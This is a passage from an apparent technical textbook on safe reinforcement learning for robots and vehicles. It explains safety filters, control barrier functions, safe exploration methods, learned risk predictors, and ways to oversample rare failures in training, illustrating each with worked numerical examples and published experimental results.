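Ames and colleagues also state that if some controller can keep the system in a closed and bounded safe set, then h meets the requirement for some α, under a mild condition on h. The method therefore doesn't rule out problems that another controller could solve, but the designer still has to find a suitable h. For the robot, distance from the wall would not work as h, because it is still positive at 1 m, where a robot moving at 2 m/s can no longer stop.

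### Expanding a known safe region

A designer who cannot write down a model may still have a working controller. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) start their PI-SRL algorithm from such a controller, the *baseline*, which they assume is safe but far from optimal.

The agent keeps a memory of cases, each of which pairs a state with an action. A new state is *known* if it lies within a set distance of a stored case. The algorithm has two phases:

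1. **Copying the baseline.** In a known state, the agent takes the action of the nearest case. In an unknown state, the baseline acts and the algorithm stores what it did.
2. **Improving on it.** In known states, the agent adds a little random noise to its actions. If this leads to an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the agent is back in a known one. The algorithm updates its memory only from episodes whose total reward is close to the best so far.

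Copying an existing controller in the first phase is not trivial. When García and Fernández simply recorded a helicopter controller for 100 episodes, they collected 600,000 cases, but the copy crashed continuously. Its small errors added up until it reached states that the recordings did not cover.

In the second phase, the designer controls the risk through the amount of noise. Without noise, the agent stays safe but learns nothing new. Increasing the noise helps it find new behaviour faster but makes it more likely to reach a harmful state.

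PI-SRL measures risk by unfamiliarity, which is a crude substitute for danger. It treats a harmless new corridor as risky, and it would treat a staircase as safe if it were close enough to a stored case, although the method assumes that this never happens. The baseline's advice in unknown states only has to be safer than random exploration. PI-SRL therefore reduces crashes but can't guarantee that none will happen.

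Other methods replace the distance to stored cases with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every state and action. The margin is narrow near past data and wide elsewhere. The agent may take an action only if the worst value within that margin is safe.

Suppose the robot has 2 m of clear floor and has tested its brakes only at 1 m/s. For 1.8 m/s, the model predicts a stopping distance between 1.1 and 2.3 m, so the filter forbids that speed. For 1.5 m/s, the range is 0.9 to 1.5 m, so the robot may try it. The result narrows the range for 1.8 m/s to between 1.4 and 1.8 m, so the filter now allows that speed too. The safe set has grown, and if the margins of error are right, the robot has never risked a collision.

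A set that grows in this way can leave out good policies. If the agent can get from its current policy to a much better one only through policies that break the limit, it will never reach the better one. Guarantees of optimality therefore usually cover only the policies that an agent can reach from its starting point by safe changes.

### Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning

The method by Vignola and colleagues, SBSRL, also uses a Gaussian process, but checks whole policies instead of single actions. It starts by drawing a large number of models of how the system might move. In each episode, it then does the following:

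1. Adjust every sampled model so that it stays within the range that the data still allow.
2. Find the policies whose expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget in *every* sampled model.
3. From these, choose the policy with the highest predicted return, subject to a minimum amount of uncertainty in the states it is expected to visit.
4. Run the policy for one episode and add the data.

The requirement in step 3 makes the agent explore only when it would not learn enough by following the most rewarding policy. Learning stops when no safe policy meets the requirement, because the remaining uncertainty is then too small to matter much.

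Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost is within budget in every episode, including the first. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on the final policy, but it still only limits an average. The jamming policy from earlier, which scrapes a wall 100 times in 1% of runs, would meet a budget of one scrape per run.

The proof assumes that the designer knows an upper bound on the error of the initial model, and that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, for every system within that bound. It also needs enough samples for at least one of them to be close to the real system. The required number is at least

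log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of state variables, B bounds the error of the initial model, φ grows as the match has to be closer, and δ is the permitted chance that no sample is close enough. With B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, two state variables need about 1,200 samples and four need about 490,000. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice, but the guarantee no longer applies if the designer uses fewer.

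In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within its limit at every iteration. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model broke the limit in both tasks. Vignola and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres. They used an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process and started from recorded drives. The car improved on its first policy and stayed safe throughout the three training runs. This result is promising for real hardware, but the theorem does not cover neural networks, so the evidence is limited to this one task.

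### Safe-Support Q-Learning

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, set the stricter goal of visiting no unsafe states during training. Their agent collects data only with a fixed *behaviour policy* that they assume stays in the safe set. The policy can be a hand-written controller with some randomness added, or a neural network that imitates a dataset of safe runs. When training uses a dataset, the agent doesn't act during training.

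An agent that never sees harm faces a problem in Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Nothing in the data shows that driving into a wall is bad, so the agent may overestimate its value. Lim and colleagues counter this by favouring actions that the behaviour policy is likely to take. The probability of each action in the final policy is proportional to

π_b(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

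where π_b is the behaviour policy, smoothed so that no action has a probability of exactly zero, and λ sets how closely the final policy follows it.

The formula discourages unfamiliar actions but does not forbid them. Suppose the smoothed behaviour policy brakes with probability 99% and speeds up with probability 1%, and the agent wrongly estimates that speeding up is better by 3. The final policy then speeds up 2.7% of the time with λ = 3 and 17% of the time with λ = 1.

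The paper shows that the equation for Q has a unique solution, but it does not show that the final policy is safe. Safety during training depends entirely on the behaviour policy. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that in practice this policy may have a small chance of visiting unsafe states, and that a policy copied from a dataset is not strictly safe when it runs.

They tested the method on two small tasks: navigating an icy grid of 16 squares with holes in it, and balancing a pole on a cart. On the grid, the agent outperformed its behaviour policy without visiting the holes. On the cart, it usually kept the pole closer to upright than other methods with similar returns. But when the estimate of the behaviour policy was poor, the agent was overcautious and earned low returns, while some of the other methods did better by going beyond the data.

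### Agents that come to depend on a filter

A filter can hide the consequences of bad decisions from the agent. Suppose the robot proposes to drive at a wall at full speed, the filter brakes, and the robot then completes its delivery. If the training data pair the proposal with the reward that followed, driving at the wall appears to have worked.

Hamilton and colleagues tested how often agents come to rely on a filter in this way. They trained 880 agents in simulation, 10 for each of 88 set-ups. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, with a speed limit that tightened near the target. When the filter intervened, the researchers recorded either the agent's proposed action, the proposed action with a small penalty, or the filter's action instead. They also trained agents without a filter, some with a penalty for breaking the limits and some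 without. They then ran each final policy 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

The table shows how often agents succeeded at the task after training with PPO and a simplex filter that simulates its backup controller.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
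| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes become dependent on interventions. The outcome varied between agents that differed only in their random seed. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely but did not prevent it in two-dimensional docking.

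An agent's success rate doesn't show whether it relies on the filter for safety. In tests of another simplex filter, which used a formula for the safe set, unpenalised agents docked in 85% of two-dimensional tests with the filter and 83% without it. But without the filter, they broke a safety limit at about 155 of an average of 230 steps, while penalised agents broke one at about one step in 700. The unpenalised agents relied on the filter to keep to the speed limit.

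Recording the filter's action worked badly with PPO. On the pendulum, agents trained this way needed about 28 interventions in 200 steps, and without the filter they lasted 65 steps on average. In the two-dimensional docking test with the formula-based filter, they never docked. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the filter's corrections kept the agents from exploring alternatives.

The study also compared PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that puts more weight on exploration, and found that SAC agents depended less on the filter. This is weak evidence in SAC's favour, because in the two-dimensional docking results for the formula-based filter, SAC agents almost never docked, with or without it. The rewards had also been designed with PPO in mind.

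Across all the experiments, the most reliable way to train an agent to work without a filter was to train it without one and penalise violations. This is only an option in a simulator, where violations do no harm. If training has to be safe throughout, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a filter with a penalty for interventions. They also found that simplex filters led to better agents than filters that choose the nearest permitted action. They attribute this to simplex filters intervening only at the last moment, which lets the agent see more varied situations.

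### Keeping the filter on after deployment

One way to deal with dependence is to keep the filter permanently. The designer should then test the policy and the filter together, because they will run together. Training an agent that rarely needs the filter is still worthwhile. In the docking test, the formula-based filter intervened at about 242 steps per episode for unpenalised agents and at about one step for penalised agents. If a sensor fault disables the filter, a penalised agent will probably still behave well, while an unpenalised agent will start speeding at once.

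The backup controller also needs testing, since the guarantee depends on it. In the pendulum task, the filter simulated the proposed action for one step, then the backup controller for up to 100 steps. If the pendulum tipped too far at any point in the simulation, the filter rejected the action. This check is easier to set up than a formula for the safe set, but takes more computation at every step.

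The delivery robot's obvious backup is to brake and stand still. A helicopter cannot do that, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. Even the robot will stand in the corridor forever if the policy keeps proposing to drive forward and the filter keeps braking. The designer needs another rule for such cases, like turning around or calling for help.

Conditions can also change after deployment. If a new floor polish halves the robot's braking to 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 m to stop from 2 m/s. A filter still set to 1 m/s² will start braking 2 m from the wall, and the robot will hit it at about 1.4 m/s. The robot can detect the change by comparing its predicted and actual stopping distances during ordinary deliveries. A sudden rise in interventions by the filter is another warning sign.

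A filter can update itself from new data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems with unknown dynamics, starting from a small safe set. The method estimates the states from which the agent can stay safe for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε, and allows only actions that meet this standard. With N = 100 and ε = 1%, the agent could still fail in almost 10% of 1,000-step runs.

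Hashimoto and colleagues' proof covers the estimate for a set fixed in advance, with separate data for each stage of the calculation. It doesn't automatically cover a filter that repeatedly searches for a larger set using the same data. They call that version a practical template. A cautious designer could let the filter tighten its limits automatically but require a person to approve any loosening.

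### What happens when the model is wrong

As critics point out, the safety guarantees of these methods hold only if the model is accurate. Methods without an explicit model have a similar limitation, because they too assume something that the agent cannot check without risk.

| Method | What has to be true | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Logical shield | The model includes everything the environment might do | An unforeseen event leads to a state with no safe action |
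| Control barrier function | The equations of motion and braking limits are right | The robot passes the point where it can still stop |
| PI-SRL | Known states are harmless, and the baseline can cope with unknown ones | Noise leads the agent into danger, or the baseline fails to recover |
| SBSRL | The bound on the initial model's error is right | No sampled model resembles the real system |
| Safe-Support Q-Learning | The behaviour policy stays in the safe set | Collecting the data causes harm |

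Alshiekh and colleagues require only a coarse model, as long as it allows for everything the real environment can do. The robot's designer does not need to know the exact braking deceleration on each floor, only that it is never below 0.5 m/s². But with 2 m of clear floor, this pessimistic assumption limits the robot to 1.4 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

Ames and colleagues also reply that a control barrier function pushes the system back if noise or modelling errors take it out of the safe set. Outside the set h is negative, so the condition forces h to rise. This works for a robot that has drifted slightly out of its lane, but not for one that has started braking too late. The robot that is 1.9 m from the wall at 2 m/s would have to brake harder than 1 m/s², which it cannot do. The recovery result applies only where the machine can also meet the condition outside the safe set.

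Methods such as SBSRL treat the model as uncertain and check many possible versions of it. This protects against errors of the expected kind and size. However, the bound on the error is an assumption, and if it is too small, sampling more versions will not reveal the mistake.

The best argument for filters is that their assumptions are easier to check than the policy. An engineer can measure a robot's braking distance on the worst floor in the building in an afternoon, but no one can inspect a neural network with thousands of weights and be sure that it will never steer the robot into a wall. The filter also keeps working when the policy changes, so the designer does not have to repeat the analysis after every update. But a filter only covers the hazards that its designer thought to include. One that measures the distance to walls will not stop the robot from driving down a staircase, and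 one that treats people as stationary will brake too late when someone walks towards the robot. If the robot takes two seconds and 2 m to stop, a visitor approaching at 1 m/s covers another 2 m in that time, so the robot needs 4 m of clear floor.

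## Learning to recognise danger without causing harm

A safety filter stops the delivery robot at walls because someone calculated its braking distance. For hazards that are harder to describe, such as a stack of parcels about to topple, the designer can train a *risk predictor*, a model that estimates the probability of failure from the robot's state and proposed action. The predictor has to learn from examples of failure, and a careful robot produces very few. If the robot falls in 0.1% of runs and each run has 100 steps, only one step in 100,000 ends in a fall. A predictor that rated every step as safe would be right 99.999% of the time without preventing any falls.

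### Where examples of danger come from

Existing driving logs are easy to obtain and record real events, but *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the most serious events make up only a tiny fraction of them. Simulators can produce as many crashes as the designer wants, though not always useful ones. Ruan and colleagues object to methods that train the surrounding cars to cause collisions without respecting the physical limits of vehicles, because no driver could have avoided some of the resulting crashes. A risk predictor trained on many such crashes might learn that every nearby car is dangerous, whatever the driver does. The method in *ScenePilot* looks for crashes that the driving software fails to prevent but that braking or steering could have avoided.

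The designer can also stage failures, for example by steering a slow robot into a padded wall. This produces real examples and lets the designer limit the damage, but it covers only failures that someone thought to stage. Alternatively, a learned model can generate imaginary behaviour for a person to label.

The last source is the agent's own early mistakes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) accept that an agent in an unknown environment will inevitably reach some unsafe states, and try to help it learn from them quickly.

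| Source | Cost | Realism | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old logs | Low, apart from labelling | High, if the machine and surroundings are similar | None beyond what has already happened |
| Staged failures | Staff time and repairs | High for the failures staged | Small and supervised |
| Simulator | High to build, low per failure | Depends on the physics and on how the failures arise | None |
| Imagined behaviour | A learned model and a person's time | Limited by the model | None while labelling, but possibly some while collecting data for the model |
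| Early real failures | Repairs and interrupted training | Highest | Real and hard to control |

Staging failures is probably the best starting point for a physical robot whose failures can be made to do little damage. It does not help with failures that nobody could stage responsibly, such as hitting a pedestrian.

### Training the predictor

Every recorded state gets a label c, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A simulator can supply the labels automatically. On a real robot, they might come from a force sensor or a person. The predictor has to recognise the steps that lead to a failure as well as the failure itself, so training passes the risk backwards from each state to the one before it. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use the rule

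Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q is the predicted risk of taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy takes there. If s is a failure state, the risk is 1. Otherwise, it is the expected risk at the next step multiplied by a discount factor γ, which is separate from the discount on reward. For each recorded step, the algorithm calculates the right-hand side using a slowly changing copy of the predictor, then moves the predictor's output towards the result.

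With γ = 0.85, a failure that is certain to happen has a risk of 0.85 when it is one step away and 0.20 when it is ten steps away. If the designer sets the alarm threshold at 0.35, the predictor can flag that failure up to six steps ahead. At the same threshold, γ = 0.5 would give one step of warning and γ = 0.99 would give 104. A higher γ gives earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it is too high, the predicted risk spreads over so much of the state space that safe and unsafe states become difficult to tell apart.

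The threshold isn't an ordinary probability. A 40% chance of failure at the next step gives a risk of 0.34, which is below the threshold, while a certain failure six steps away gives 0.38. The designer therefore has to choose γ and the threshold together.

Zhang and Guo train a classifier instead. They point out that it is hard to label a state and action as safe, because that would mean they never lead to harm. Their classifier compares steps from runs that ended in failure with steps from all runs, so it needs no "safe" labels. Suppose 2% of the delivery robot's runs end in a fall, and driving fast in the lobby makes up 10% of the steps in those runs but only 0.4% of steps overall. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that such a step belongs to a run with a fall is

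0.10 × 0.02 / 0.004 = 50%

During training, Zhang and Guo stop an episode when the predicted risk passes a threshold. If risk rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a 100-step run that ends in a fall, a threshold of 0.5 stops the run at step 50 and a threshold of 0.9 stops it at step 90. The higher threshold lets the agent explore longer but leaves less room for error.

Failures are rare in most datasets, so designers often increase their influence on training. Ruan and colleagues, for example, give collisions extra weight. This helps the predictor detect collisions but can make its predicted probabilities of collision too high, just as wetting the floor on purpose raised the robot's raw fall rate. The designer should therefore set the threshold on data with natural proportions of safe and unsafe outcomes, or correct for the change with importance weights.

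### Recovery RL

Recovery RL combines a risk predictor with two policies. The *task policy* tries to earn reward, and the *recovery policy* tries to reduce the predicted risk. Training works as follows:

1. Collect examples of failure before the agent starts to learn the task.
2. Train the predictor and the recovery policy on these examples.
3. At each step, let the task policy propose an action.
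4. If the predicted risk is above the threshold, carry out the recovery policy's action instead.
5. Update both policies and the predictor with the result.

For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In another task, a simulated gripper had to lift a red block without toppling the objects around it. The researchers guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements once it was close. They recorded 20,000 steps this way, 363 of which contained a violation.

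When the recovery policy takes over, the algorithm trains the task policy as if the task policy's proposed action had produced the result. Without this step, the agent rarely completed the block task, because it kept proposing actions without learning that they led to a takeover. However, the task policy can come to depend on these takeovers, as agents can on a safety filter.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe methods, including a Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty, on six simulated tasks. They scored each method by dividing its successes plus one by its violations plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. It scored about three times higher on a real surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, using only camera images.

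The comparison was reasonably fair, since every competing method that used a risk predictor got the same failure data. But methods that cause different amounts of harm can get the same score. A method with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, and so does one with 9 successes and no violations. Someone who cannot accept any violations would much prefer the second.

Training the predictor on failures beforehand mattered more than updating it later. In the block task, performance dropped sharply without this prior training, but 1,000 recorded steps worked almost as well as 20,000. If violations were as common in the smaller dataset as in the larger one, it contained only about 18. In both block tasks, a recovery policy that used a learned model to plan several steps ahead did much better than one that directly chose the action with the lowest predicted risk, perhaps because planning compensated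 for errors in the predictor.

### Checking risk during an action

Recovery RL checks an action only once, before it begins. If the delivery robot decides to drive 3 m and someone steps into its path after 1 m, Recovery RL can't interrupt the drive. *Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) moves the risk predictor into the fast control loop that carries out each action. In its navigation task, an action can move the agent by up to 3 units, but the controller moves it in steps of 0.2, so the predictor can interrupt a long action at any of about 15 points and hand control to the recovery policy.

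The predictor now has to evaluate much smaller movements than the task policy proposes. Zhang and colleagues found that it learned poorly from data in which all action sizes were equally common, so they included more small actions. They also discarded safe steps until at least 5% of the navigation data were violations.

The table compares Bresa with a method like Recovery RL that checks only once per action. The figures are averages over 12 training runs in simulation.

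| Task | Episodes | Successes, Bresa | Violations, Bresa | Successes, one check | Violations, one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 120 | 61.8 | 1.1 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Maze, by touch | 500 | 81.6 | 165.6 | 10.5 | 271.1 |

In the maze, a robot arm had to feel its way through a channel without pressing on anything with more than 30 newtons of force. Bresa was clearly better than the older design, but it still broke the limit in a third of its training episodes, too often for most real machines. Zhang and colleagues trained in simulation and moved only their best agent, after further training, to a real arm. The agent completed all ten test runs without breaking the limit, even when a person pushed the arm with a stick. Ten runs are encouraging but prove little, because an agent that fails in a quarter of its runs would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

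### Labelling imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that lets a person teach an agent which states are dangerous without the agent having to enter them. ReQueST first uses recorded movements to train a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then generates imaginary behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. These labels train a group of neural networks to predict reward. The agent acts in the real environment only after the person is satisfied with the predictions.

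Random imaginary behaviour would waste the person's time, so ReQueST searches for four kinds of example:

- behaviour about which the networks disagree
- behaviour with a high predicted reward, which may reveal that the networks are rewarding the wrong thing
- behaviour with a low predicted reward, which supplies more examples of danger
- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled

For each kind, the search maximises

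J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where τ is the imagined behaviour, J measures how well it fits the chosen kind and p is its probability under the learned model. A high λ keeps the examples realistic. A low λ allows stranger examples, which may be more informative but harder for a person to judge.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. During training it started near the goal, far from the trap, but in the final test it started near the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that could ask for labels only on states the agent had visited. One followed the policy with the highest predicted reward and the other moved at random. Both could learn about the trap only by entering it, which they almost never did during training. In the final test, their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never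 entered the trap.

The test strongly favoured ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues programmed the rules of movement instead of having the model learn them, and they set λ to zero so that ReQueST could generate queries about any position, including ones the agent could not reach in one step. They describe this setting as a sanity check. When the final test used the same starting point as training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. In every experiment, a program that knew the correct labels stood in for the person.

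A car racing game provides better evidence because ReQueST had to learn how the game worked from images. ReQueST again beat both alternatives, and leaving out the examples with low predicted reward hurt performance the most. However, the model had learned from random driving, which would be dangerous in a real car. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe expert demonstrations, or reusing one model for many tasks to spread the initial harm across them. Safe demonstrations would reduce the harm, but a model trained without examples of skids may predict them poorly.

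### Testing a risk predictor

A predictor can miss a hazard, raise a false alarm or give a confident estimate for a state unlike anything in its training data. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) tests for all three. Its method keeps Recovery RL's two policies, but the recovery policy also takes over when the predictor has too little evidence for its estimate. One task was to plug a USB connector into a slot on a real circuit board without pressing too hard or touching protected areas. The table shows how well three predictors classified whole runs, first in familiar conditions and then with extra objects and rearranged cables.

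| Predictor | Unsafe runs flagged, familiar | Safe runs passed, familiar | Unsafe runs flagged, changed | Safe runs passed, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single risk estimate | 58% | 81% | 51% | 65% |
| Several networks combined | 82% | 75% | 43% | 85% |
| SEVI | 82% | 86% | 57% | 91% |

To test for missed hazards, the designer can keep some failed runs out of training and count how many the predictor flags while there is still time to recover. With only fifty failed runs, the true miss rate could be almost 6% even if the predictor flags them all. Taking the higher of two separately trained risk estimates makes misses less likely. Recovery RL does this, as does the self-driving method in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026).

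The designer should also check whether the recovery policy was already in control when each violation happened. In Recovery RL's original block task, it was in control for at least 95% of violations, so improving the recovery policy or switching to it earlier would have helped most. On the surgical robot, it was not in control for any violation, so the predictor had missed every hazard that led to one. For some robots, the designer can verify the recovery behaviour separately. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) certifies in advance a region from which a trusted recovery behaviour will succeed. Learned recovery policies lack this guarantee.

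False alarms can make a robot useless. If the predictor wrongly flags 2% of safe steps, the delivery robot will have about 2,000 false alarms in 1,000 runs of 100 steps. On the long route, it would have fallen only once in those runs. More training may not fix this, because the recovery policy takes over after each alarm and the robot's original action is never tested. A missed hazard, by contrast, leads to a failure that the predictor can learn from.

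The designer can measure false alarms by running the predictor on recorded successful runs without letting it intervene. In a simulator, the designer can also let the task policy continue after an alarm and count how often it fails. If interventions during training stay frequent as the task policy improves, many of them may be false alarms. In one of Shithil and Liu's training runs, SEVI intervened less often over time, and after 175 minutes it succeeded in 84% of attempts, compared with 69% for the predictor with a single estimate.

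To test for misplaced confidence, the designer can leave one kind of hazard, such as staircases, out of training and check whether the predictor's uncertainty is high for that hazard. The designer can also vary the amount of training data. Shithil and Liu trained their predictor on 10%, 50% and 100% of the runs from one dangerous region, and its uncertainty about that region fell as the data increased. The designer should also check *calibration*, meaning whether events with a predicted probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time.

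In the USB task, using uncertainty as a second reason to intervene reduced unsafe events from 32 to 15 per three-hour training session. Without it, SEVI's predictor did little better than the single risk estimate, which led to 35 unsafe events. The full version still missed 43% of unsafe runs in the changed conditions, and more than half in a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg. A state that is unfamiliar to the predictor may also be unfamiliar to the recovery policy, which learned from a limited set of demonstrations. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a robot with an unreliable recovery policy could use the alarm to call a human supervisor instead.

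## Making risky situations more frequent in training

Training a policy requires examples of failure as much as training a risk predictor does. Suppose the delivery robot could halve its falls on the long route by slowing down at corners. Its overall fall rate would drop from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the designer would need about 24,000 runs at each speed for the difference to reach two standard errors. On wet floors alone, the rates would be 2.5% and 1.25%, and about 940 runs at each speed would be enough. Wetting the floor on purpose would therefore cut the number of runs by about 96%.

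Detecting an improvement takes more runs as the robot gets better. If it already fell a tenth as often, detecting the same proportional improvement would take 240,000 ordinary runs at each speed.

### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) explain that safety-critical events are so rare that most of the data contain little information about them. They call this problem the *curse of rarity*. Human drivers, for example, have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles.

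Liu and Feng (2022), in a preprint of the article, work out what rarity does to a policy gradient. Let X be the contribution of one sample to the gradient estimate, and let ρ be the share of samples that are safety-critical. Suppose the contributions of all the other samples average zero, so that they add noise but no information. The algorithm can then replace those contributions with zeros, and its estimate will still be correct on average. If X² is also as large, on average, in ordinary samples as in critical ones, then

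variance with the zeros ≤ ρ × variance without them

With one critical sample in a million, ignoring the rest cuts the variance at least a millionfold.

Liu and Feng acknowledge that the assumption about X² is most plausible early in training, when the network's weights are still random. The other assumption fits an agent whose only goal is to avoid crashes, but a robot that also has to deliver parcels learns a great deal from uneventful runs. Ignoring ordinary samples doesn't increase the number of critical ones. A million natural samples would still contain only one critical sample, so the designer also has to make critical events happen more often.

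### Where the designer can intervene

A designer can change what the agent meets in four places.

| What changes | Example with the robot | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Start more runs at the lobby entrance | The robot may seldom arrive there in that way |
| Environment condition | Wet the floor in half the runs | The designer must be able to control the condition |
| Behaviour of others | Train a program to step into the robot's path | The program may find attacks that nobody would make |
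| Use of stored experience | Reuse recorded falls more often | No new falls enter the data |

The third option is *adversarial training*. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, one agent pursues the task while a second agent learns to disrupt it. This adversary is a trained program, unlike the one in the CVaR theorem, which was a mathematical device that altered probabilities. Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues object that the disruptions may not resemble the variation in a real environment.

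The fourth option, *risk-weighted replay*, applies to algorithms that keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that they sample repeatedly during training. It samples steps with a high estimated risk more often. Prioritised experience replay, a well-known method, instead favours the steps whose outcomes the agent predicted worst. Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues suggest that a failure predictor for single steps could set the priorities in risk-weighted replay.

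Replay reuses recorded falls, so the robot doesn't have to fall again. But if the buffer holds only 20 falls, drawing each one 50 times gives the algorithm 1,000 examples of the same 20 events. A neural network may memorise details that had nothing to do with the falls, such as the colour of a poster near the spot where three of them happened. The other three methods can produce failures that the agent has never seen before.

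### How oversampling changes the best policy

In the version where a fall has a return of −100, the robot's average return depends on the share w of runs with a wet floor:

short route: 10 − 55w

long route: 6 − 2.65w

By these formulas, a robot that maximises the average switches to the long route once the floor is wet in w = 7.6% of its training runs, well below the 50% described earlier. Doubling the natural share of 4% is therefore enough to change what the robot learns.

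In the real building, the robot would then earn about 5.9 per delivery instead of 7.8. It would also fall one-twentieth as often, which the designer may well prefer. If so, the designer can express that preference directly with a budget or a larger penalty, whereas uncorrected oversampling makes the robot's caution depend on how often the floor happened to be wet during training.

A cost budget can become impossible to meet when training makes risky situations more frequent. With wet floors in half the runs, the measured fall rates are 25% on the short route and 1.25% on the long one. Both exceed the budget of 0.5%, so a Lagrangian method would keep raising its penalty, even though the long route is well within the budget in the real building.

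Importance weights restore the original averages, as the earlier calculation with the robot showed. Whether the designer needs them depends partly on what the agent can observe. Suppose the robot again has a sensor that detects water before the robot chooses a route. On a dry floor, the short route returns 10 and the long one returns 6. On a wet floor, they return −45 and 3.35 on average. The short route is therefore best on a dry floor and the long one on a wet floor, however often each occurs. Oversampling wet floors then gives the robot more practice on them without changing which route is best, provided that its network can represent both choices.

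The sensor doesn't solve the problem with the budget, because the budget limits an average over all runs. The robot that chooses correctly on both kinds of floor falls in 0.1% of natural runs, but in 1.25% of runs if half the floors are wet. An algorithm that measures cost without weights would still reject this policy.

Choosing which experiences to replay by their outcome can bias what a robot learns, however good its sensors are. Suppose a robot falls on half its crossings of a wet lobby floor. If the replay buffer returns each fall three times as often as each safe crossing, 75% of the replayed crossings will be falls, and the robot will learn the wrong value for crossing that floor. The designer can prevent this by giving each replayed fall a third of the weight of a replayed safe crossing.

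Weighting can make estimates less precise, because a few heavily weighted runs can dominate an average. With wet floors in half the runs, a dry run has a weight of 1.92 and a wet run 0.08. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 such runs estimate a general average about as precisely as 540 equally weighted ones, although they are far better for estimating falls. If the building has ten independent hazards like the wet floor, and the designer raises the frequency of each from 4% to 50%, the weights multiply and 1,000 runs are equivalent to about two. Liu and Feng note that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and give this as the reason most importance sampling methods for driving handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

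### Rejecting easy episodes with CoachNet

CoachNet, the failure predictor by Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues, does not use importance weights. It also works without control over the environment's conditions, because it lets episodes begin naturally and cuts most of the easy ones short.

The designer first trains the agent in the ordinary way until it reaches a certain average reward. The algorithm then records episodes and labels each one 1 if the agent failed within a set number of steps and 0 otherwise. The predictor trains on these labels. Its input is the first five states of an episode and the agent's "age", meaning how far the agent's training has progressed. One part of the network predicts the states that will follow, and another uses them to estimate the probability of failure, f.

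Including the agent's age lets the predictor learn from mistakes the agent now makes less often. This works only if early and late versions of the agent fail in similar situations. If a walking robot first falls because it can't balance and later falls because it runs too fast, the early falls don't help much in predicting the later ones. Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues found enough similarity in their tasks for the predictor to work.

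After five steps, the algorithm lets the episode continue with probability

p = min(f^α + μ, 1)

The exponent α compensates for predictions that are systematically too high or too low. The constant μ gives every episode some chance of continuing, so the agent can still encounter an episode that the predictor wrongly rates as easy. If the algorithm rejects an episode, it starts another.

Suppose 10% of episodes would end in failure, and the predictor gives f = 0.88 for all of those and f = 0.19 for the rest. With α = 1 and μ = 0.1, the algorithm accepts 98% of the failing episodes and 29% of the others, so failures make up 27% of the episodes that the agent completes. For each episode it accepts, the algorithm rejects about 1.8 others, which uses nine steps, very few if a full episode has 1,000.

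During training, μ rises gradually to 1. At μ = 0.5, the share of failures in this example would be 14%. At μ = 1, the algorithm accepts every episode and the share returns to 10%. Amirloo Abolfathi and colleagues argue that bias matters most near the end of training, because the policy and the states it visits are changing anyway earlier on. This is reasonable, but the earlier updates are still biased, so the last part of training must be long enough to undo any behavior that suited only the harder mix of episodes.

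The CoachNet experiments used three simulated robots that had to move forward: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a HalfCheetah. The figures of 0.88 and 0.19 in the example are the predictor's averages for the hopper. Across the three robots, the average prediction was between 0.84 and 0.97 for episodes that ended in failure and between 0.14 and 0.25 for successful ones. A simpler network that did not predict future states separated the two much less clearly, averaging 0.57 to 0.73 for failed episodes and 0.32 to 0.49 for successful ones.

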